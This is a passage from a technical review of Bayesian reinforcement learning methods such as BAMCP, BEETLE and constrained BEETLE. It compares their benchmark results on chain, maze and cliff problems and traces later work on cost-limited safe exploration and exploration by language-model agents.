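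Updating the belief on every simulated branch is expensive unless the belief has a simple form, such as a Dirichlet distribution. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, removed this cost with Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one model from the current belief.
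2. Simulate a path through the search tree as if that model were true. At each point, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has seldom tried.
3. On leaving the known part of the tree, add a new point and follow a simple default policy to estimate the remaining reward.
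4. Use the total to update the averages along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root.

BAMCP never updates the belief inside the tree. It doesn't need to, because simulations whose model makes an outcome likely reach the branch after that outcome more often. In the two-step example, BAMCP would draw θ uniformly for each simulation. Simulations with a high θ are more likely to reach the branch that follows a success, so the average θ there is 2/3, the same as after a belief update. Guez and colleagues proved that this holds in general, and that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. They also drew only the transition probabilities that each simulation needed, which made the program 35 times faster on one maze.

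That maze has 264 states and three flags to collect. Over 20,000 steps, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP scored 965, a variant of BOSS 671, BFS3 241 and the exploration bonus 185. BFS3 did poorly because the maze gives no reward until the agent completes it. BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until it has searched the whole tree to the depth of a solution, even if one simulation has already found a solution. BAMCP's averages shift towards a successful path as soon as a simulation finds one. On a simpler problem with two loops, all four methods scored between 372 and 388. Guez and colleagues did not include BEETLE in the comparison.

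These methods have an advantage over BEETLE because they work only on beliefs reachable from the current one and need no basis functions or projection. BAMCP can also use priors that a table of Dirichlet counts cannot express. Guez and colleagues ran it on an infinite grid where the chance of a reward in each cell is the product of two unknown parameters, one for its row and one for its column. BEETLE could not run on this problem because it stores separate functions for each state.

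The search has to run while the agent is acting. At 1.5 seconds per step, 20,000 steps take more than eight hours, and another agent in the same maze would need the same time again. BEETLE plans once, and any number of agents can then use the policy. A short search can also be wrong. Guez and colleagues acknowledged that the action-selection rule has no guarantee when the number of simulations is limited, and that it can overlook a good plan for a long time if the surrounding plans are poor.

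### One environment or an average over many

BEETLE's defenders could argue that a low score on the full chain does not prove its policy is bad, because the chain is a single environment and a Bayes-optimal policy is only supposed to have the best average over the prior. Wang, Won and colleagues made the same distinction about their own method, which they tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Against 1,000 random opponents, their method averaged 928, compared with 842 for Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and 943 for an agent that knew each opponent's strategy. But against one particular opponent, it scored 596 and Q-learning scored 659.

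The reply is partly convincing for the full chain, because the uniform prior makes such an environment almost impossible. In the chain, each action can lead to only two of the five states. Under the uniform prior, the other three states have a combined probability below 0.1 in about 0.4% of cases for a single state-action pair. The chance that this holds for all ten pairs is less than one in 10²⁴. A policy could therefore ignore environments like the chain with almost no effect on its average performance. But showing that BEETLE's policy was good would require measuring its average performance over the prior, which Poupart and colleagues did not do.

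In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues ran this kind of test on other methods. They objected that researchers who choose a few fixed environments know the hidden probabilities and may fit their methods to them, so they drew many environments at random and compared average discounted rewards. In one set of tests, the agents' prior was the true distribution of environments, which is the ideal case for Bayesian planning.

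An agent that always acted greedily on its current model outscored BFS3 and BAMCP, which plan over beliefs, on two of three problems. On a randomized version of the chain with three actions, the greedy agent scored 40.6, BFS3 39.8 and BAMCP 35.6, while random actions earned 31.1. On a five-by-five grid, the greedy agent scored 6.9, BAMCP 6.4 and BFS3 3.5. BAMCP had the highest score on the third problem, 3.11, but the greedy agent, this time with 10% random actions, scored 3.05. Since the prior was accurate, BAMCP's clear loss on the chain means that its search produced a policy much worse than the Bayes-optimal one.

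Castronovo and colleagues left out BEETLE, so its average performance remains unknown. Like BEETLE, their own method planned in advance, and it was among the best on all three problems. It tests a set of short formulas for choosing actions on environments drawn from the prior and keeps the one with the highest average reward. BEETLE's difficulty on the full chain may therefore have come less from planning in advance than from representing values over a 40-dimensional space with 200 basis functions.

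## Cost limits, hidden states and later uncertainty-aware agents, 2008 to 2026

### When the agent cannot see its state

BEETLE assumes that the agent always sees its current state and therefore knows which count to increase after each move. A robot with noisy sensors may not know whether it was in the kitchen or the hall before it moved, so it cannot tell which room's count to increase. Poupart and Vlassis showed that the belief then becomes a mixture of products of Dirichlet distributions. Each component has the counts that would be correct for a particular sequence of hidden states, and a weight for how likely that sequence is.

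At each step, every component splits into one for each state the agent may have been in, so the number of components can grow by a factor of |S|. The α-functions are still polynomials, and the number of terms in them can grow as fast as before.

A least-squares projection can be negative at some θ, so it works for α-functions but not for beliefs, which are probability densities. Poupart and Vlassis proposed keeping only the belief components with the largest weights. This could permanently remove components that are close to the truth but start with small weights, so they also proposed choosing which components to keep at random, in proportion to their weights. They reported no experiments, but expected pruning to do little harm in the long run because the evidence should eventually favour a few components.

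### A separate limit on cost

A BEETLE agent explores whenever it expects the information to bring enough extra reward. If exploring can damage a robot, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, but then has to decide how much reward a given amount of damage is worth. Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two apart. They modelled the environment as a constrained MDP, which has a separate cost signal C(s, a) whose expected total must stay below a bound ĉ:

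maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ

The agent knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities, so both expectations average over its belief about those probabilities as well as over chance. Their examples include a robot that might wander too far from its charging station and a route planner that learns travel times but must limit its spending on tolls.

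Under such a limit, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose an agent acts once. One action earns 10 at a cost of 1, and the other earns 2 at no cost. If the expected cost cannot exceed 0.5, the agent cannot always take the costly action, and always taking the free one earns only 2. Choosing each with probability 1/2 earns 6 on average, at an expected cost of 0.5.

Constrained BEETLE gives each plan two α-functions, one for its expected reward at each θ and one for its expected cost. Both are polynomials because a backup treats costs the same way as rewards. The algorithm projects both onto a fixed basis.

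The agent also has to keep track of how much it may still spend. Kim and colleagues added this allowance, d, to the state and belief. It starts at ĉ, and after each action it becomes

d′ = [d − C(s, a)] / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowance of 25, an action that costs 1 leaves 24/0.99, or about 24.24. A free action raises the allowance to about 25.25.

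To choose an action, the agent solves a linear program, which is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Let Rᵢ(b) and Cᵢ(b) be the averages of plan i's two functions under the belief b. The program finds the probability wᵢ of following each plan:

maximize Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(b) subject to Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ(b) ≤ d, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0

If one plan has an expected reward of 300 and an expected cost of 80, another has 200 and 20, and the cost limit is 50, the solution gives each plan a probability of 1/2. The expected reward is then 250 and the expected cost is 50. With a single cost limit, the agent never needs to mix more than two plans. It picks one at random using these probabilities, takes that plan's first action, updates its belief and remaining cost limit, and solves the program again.

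During planning, each backup must also divide the allowance among the possible next states. An earlier algorithm for POMDPs with known dynamics divided it in proportion to each state's probability. Constrained BEETLE chooses the division as part of the linear program, so it can give more of the allowance to states where using it earns more reward.

### Tightening the limit on the chain

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the five-state chain, assigning a cost of 1 to each attempt to advance and no cost to a reset. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always advances has a total discounted cost of 100, so a bound of 100 has no effect. They ran the tied and semi-tied versions with uniform priors, averaging results over 200 runs of 1,000 steps. They left out the full version because BEETLE had not learned a near-optimal policy for it even without a cost limit.

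| Bound | Optimum | Tied: reward | Tied: cost | Semi-tied: reward | Semi-tied: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 354.77 | 354.68 ± 8.57 | 100.00 | 354.68 ± 8.57 | 100.00 |
| 75 | 325.75 | 287.70 ± 8.17 | 75.05 ± 0.14 | 287.64 ± 8.16 | 75.05 ± 0.14 |
| 50 | 296.73 | 264.97 ± 7.06 | 49.96 ± 0.09 | 256.76 ± 7.23 | 50.09 ± 0.14 |
| 25 | 238.95 | 212.19 ± 4.98 | 25.12 ± 0.13 | 204.84 ± 4.51 | 25.01 ± 0.16 |

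Once the cost limit had an effect, constrained BEETLE earned between 86% and 89% of the optimum. Always resetting incurs no cost and earns about 160. The average cost was never more than 0.5% above the bound, and the bound was always inside the 95% confidence interval. Planning took longer under tight limits because more beliefs needed a mixture of two plans. The tied version took 2.4 minutes to plan at a bound of 100 and 81 minutes at 25.

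In the 264-state maze with three flags, every action except staying at the charging station drained a battery. Without an effective limit, the agent earned 1.02. With a limit of 18, it earned 0.93 at an average cost of 17.96, and often waited at the charging station between collecting its first and second flags. Planning took more than 12 hours.

Kim and colleagues warned that the agent could still exceed the cost limit, because constrained BEETLE approximates the α-functions with a limited number of basis functions. If the projection onto these functions underestimates a plan's cost, the linear program can select a plan that breaks the limit. They hoped to prevent this by adding constraints to the projection step.

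### The 2017 successor

Poupart returned to the problem with Lee, Jang and colleagues in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (2017). They presented it as a "safe learning scenario", in which the designer needs to restrict how an agent explores. Their example was a Mars rover that must avoid ditches it could not get out of. The 2012 paper had already described constrained MDPs as a natural framework for safe exploration. In both papers, safety means avoiding harmful situations while the agent learns.

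The new method samples a finite set of beliefs and treats each pair of a state and a sampled belief as one state of an ordinary constrained MDP, so it needs no α-functions. A single linear program then gives the discounted frequency with which the agent should take each action in each pair. Updating a belief usually produces one outside the sample, so the model replaces it with a sampled belief chosen at random from those within a distance ε, favouring the most similar ones. The agent makes the same replacement while acting, so it stores a sampled belief instead of its exact counts.

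Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on a 24-state grid with a cliff. Reaching the goal earns 20 and falling off the cliff loses 10. The cost is 2 on the cliff or next to it, 1 two cells away and 0 elsewhere. The results below are for the tied version, in which the agent has to learn a single slip probability.

| Bound | Constrained BEETLE: reward | Constrained BEETLE: cost | Successor: reward | Successor: cost |
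|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 121.21 | 91.88 | 166.20 | 64.75 |
| 50 | 52.98 | 44.41 | 160.89 | 44.72 |
| 30 | −104.52 | 54.64 | 150.19 | 25.99 |

With a cost bound of 30, constrained BEETLE exceeded the bound by 82% and still earned less reward than its successor, so the 2012 warning was justified. It also earned much less at a bound of 100, which neither method reached, and this suggests that its approximation was poor even when the limit mattered little. It took about three hours to plan, compared with 1.5 minutes for the successor.

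The gap was smaller on the tied chain. With a cost bound of 25, the successor earned 235 at a cost of 23.7, while constrained BEETLE earned 219 at 25.0. With a bound of 100, constrained BEETLE earned more, 356 to 340. Some of constrained BEETLE's scores in these new runs differed from its 2012 scores by about 20 points, so the choice of sampled beliefs or other settings may affect the results.

Lee and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in the optimal reward:

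error ≤ γ R_max [τ(1 − γ) + C_max] ε / [τ(1 − γ)³]

R_max and C_max are the highest reward and cost per step. The slack τ is how far the cost limit could be lowered with some policy still meeting it. On the chain with a limit of 25, the slack is 25, because always resetting costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 10 and a maximum cost of 1, the error bound is 495,000ε. No policy can earn more than 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, so the bound is informative only if ε, a distance that can be as large as 2, is below about 0.002. The sampled beliefs came from 50 moves. After 50 moves on the tied chain, one more move without a slip changes the belief by about 0.06, and an ε of that size gives an error bound of nearly 30,000. The good results are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

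The theorem also covers only the reward, so it does not guarantee that the agent's actual cost will stay within the limit, although the successor's average cost did so in every reported test. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 50, the program predicted a cost of 49.5 and the agent incurred only 30.2, but the theorem does not rule out errors in the other direction.

### What can still go wrong in a single run

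A limit on expected cost allows a small chance of a disaster. If one run in 100 costs 2,500 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 25, which satisfies a limit of 25. The average also covers all the environments the agent considers possible, so low costs in mild ones can offset high costs in dangerous ones. Discounting also makes late accidents count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage of 1,000 at step 500 adds less than 7 to the total.

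Constrained BEETLE gives some protection in a single run because its allowance shrinks as costs accumulate. The successor's policy does not depend on past costs. If the ± values in the 2017 paper are 95% confidence intervals, as in 2012, then on the tied chain with a bound of 25 the total cost had a standard deviation between runs of about 0.3 for constrained BEETLE and 8 for the successor. But the chain always offers a free action, so an agent that has used up its allowance can avoid further costs, whereas an agent near a cliff may slip into them whatever it does. By the same calculation, the successor's costs on the tied cliff with a bound of 30 had a standard deviation of about 6 around an average of 26. If they were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the runs exceeded 30.

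Kim and colleagues suggested that a designer could rule out an action by not discounting costs and setting the bound below the cost of that action. But the bound applies to expected cost, so it must be zero to rule the action out. If the action costs 1 and the bound is 0.5, the agent may still take it in half of its runs. Kim and colleagues also mentioned stricter limits, which keep the actual total below the bound either with certainty or with a chosen probability. They used expected cost mainly because it made the optimization easier.

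### Paying for information

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a 2018 paper by Sebastian Schulze and Owain Evans, concerns agents that have to pay to see their rewards. One of its examples is a medical trial in which having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. The agent receives the reward whether or not it looks, so looking can be worthwhile only if it improves later choices.

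Thompson sampling and methods that rely on optimism fail here because they plan as if a single model were true, and an agent that knows the model has no reason to give up reward for information. Schulze and Evans therefore treated the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP and adapted BAMCP, the tree-search method of 2012. In one test, the agent chose 30 times between two actions that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and each look at a reward reduced its total reward by 0.5. A Bayes-optimal agent would look during the first few trials, but BAMCP almost never did. Beyond its search tree, BAMCP estimates rewards with a default policy that does not learn from what it observes during the simulation, so its estimates showed no benefit from looking.

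Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the default policy learn during each simulation. On 25 random environments with five states and three actions, it scored 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that accepts a penalty to see the reward the first N times the agent tries each action in each state. But on a ten-state problem with 50 episodes of five steps, the rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9. Schulze and Evans explained that BAMCP++ had to cover a far larger tree with the same number of simulations. Search from the current belief can therefore miss the value of information that becomes useful only many steps later.

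### Learned exploration in neural networks and language models

An agent cannot keep a count for every transition when the states are images or text. One alternative is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network with memory on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. The policy with the highest average reward over these tasks is, by definition, Bayes-optimal for a prior that matches the distribution of tasks. Training can therefore approximate Bayes-adaptive behaviour without backups over beliefs, although the result may be poor on tasks unlike those in training. VariBAD, a well-known method of this kind, uses one network to condense the agent's experience into an approximate belief about the current task, and its policy chooses actions from the state and this belief.

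This line of research now extends to language models. *ECHO* (2026), on training language-model agents, cites VariBAD and a 2025 paper by Shenao Zhang and colleagues on Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) notes that such agents do not reliably explore without substantial help. Its training method, LAMER, achieved higher success rates while preserving more of the original model's variety of behaviour, and the trained model also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

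*OPINE-World* (2026) tested explicit Bayesian guidance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent writes a program that models the game and uses a Bayesian score to decide what to investigate. The experiment compared this agent with two variants, one without the guidance and one that sometimes explored at random. Without guidance, the agent failed to model a button properly in one game and missed how a projectile worked in another. Random exploration seldom produced useful evidence and often interfered once the agent knew enough to pursue the goal.

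Guided exploration also sometimes led the agent to waste effort investigating things irrelevant to the goal. A Bayes-optimal agent might do this too, since it often cannot know beforehand what is relevant, but it would weigh the chance that the answer matters against the reward it could lose by investigating.

With language models, it is also unclear whether the agent uses a belief at all. Fine-tuning can make a model's choices look like those of a Bayesian decision maker even if the model does not compute them that way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) therefore examined the belief, the expected value of each option and the final choice separately, in models that recommend actions after inferring a user's preferences. It used behavioural tests, measurements of the models' internal representations and interventions on those representations.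 This question does not arise for BEETLE, because its belief is a table of counts that anyone can inspect.

### Where BEETLE stands now

The hidden-state extension and constrained BEETLE use BEETLE's polynomial α-functions and projection. The 2017 successor keeps the Bayes-adaptive formulation without the polynomials. Later work mostly shares this formulation but often credits others for it. For example, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the Bayes-adaptive MDP to Duff and to Ross and colleagues, and uses the belief to define extra rewards for exploring. Other papers cite BEETLE only as earlier work on Bayesian methods. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016), which concerns model-free methods, lists the 2006 paper among its references.

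In *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) maintain a belief about the long-run value of each action instead of about the transition probabilities, and explore by Thompson sampling. Their discussion of related work does not mention BEETLE.

Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) review Bayesian methods for decision-making agents in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*. They present BEETLE as one of two representative methods that approximate values in advance, and note the computing resources such methods need. They view BAMCP more favourably, crediting it with better convergence for a reasonable amount of computation.

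Small problems that suit BEETLE's polynomials still come up. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cancer patient in remission who, without treatment, may stay in remission or have a slow or an aggressive relapse. The three probabilities are unknown, and the doctor updates a Dirichlet belief about them over 50 visits. Cleynen and colleagues approximated the best treatment policy with Monte Carlo planning. But because the probabilities add up to 1, only two are free, so an exact α-function would have at most 1,326 terms and need no projection.
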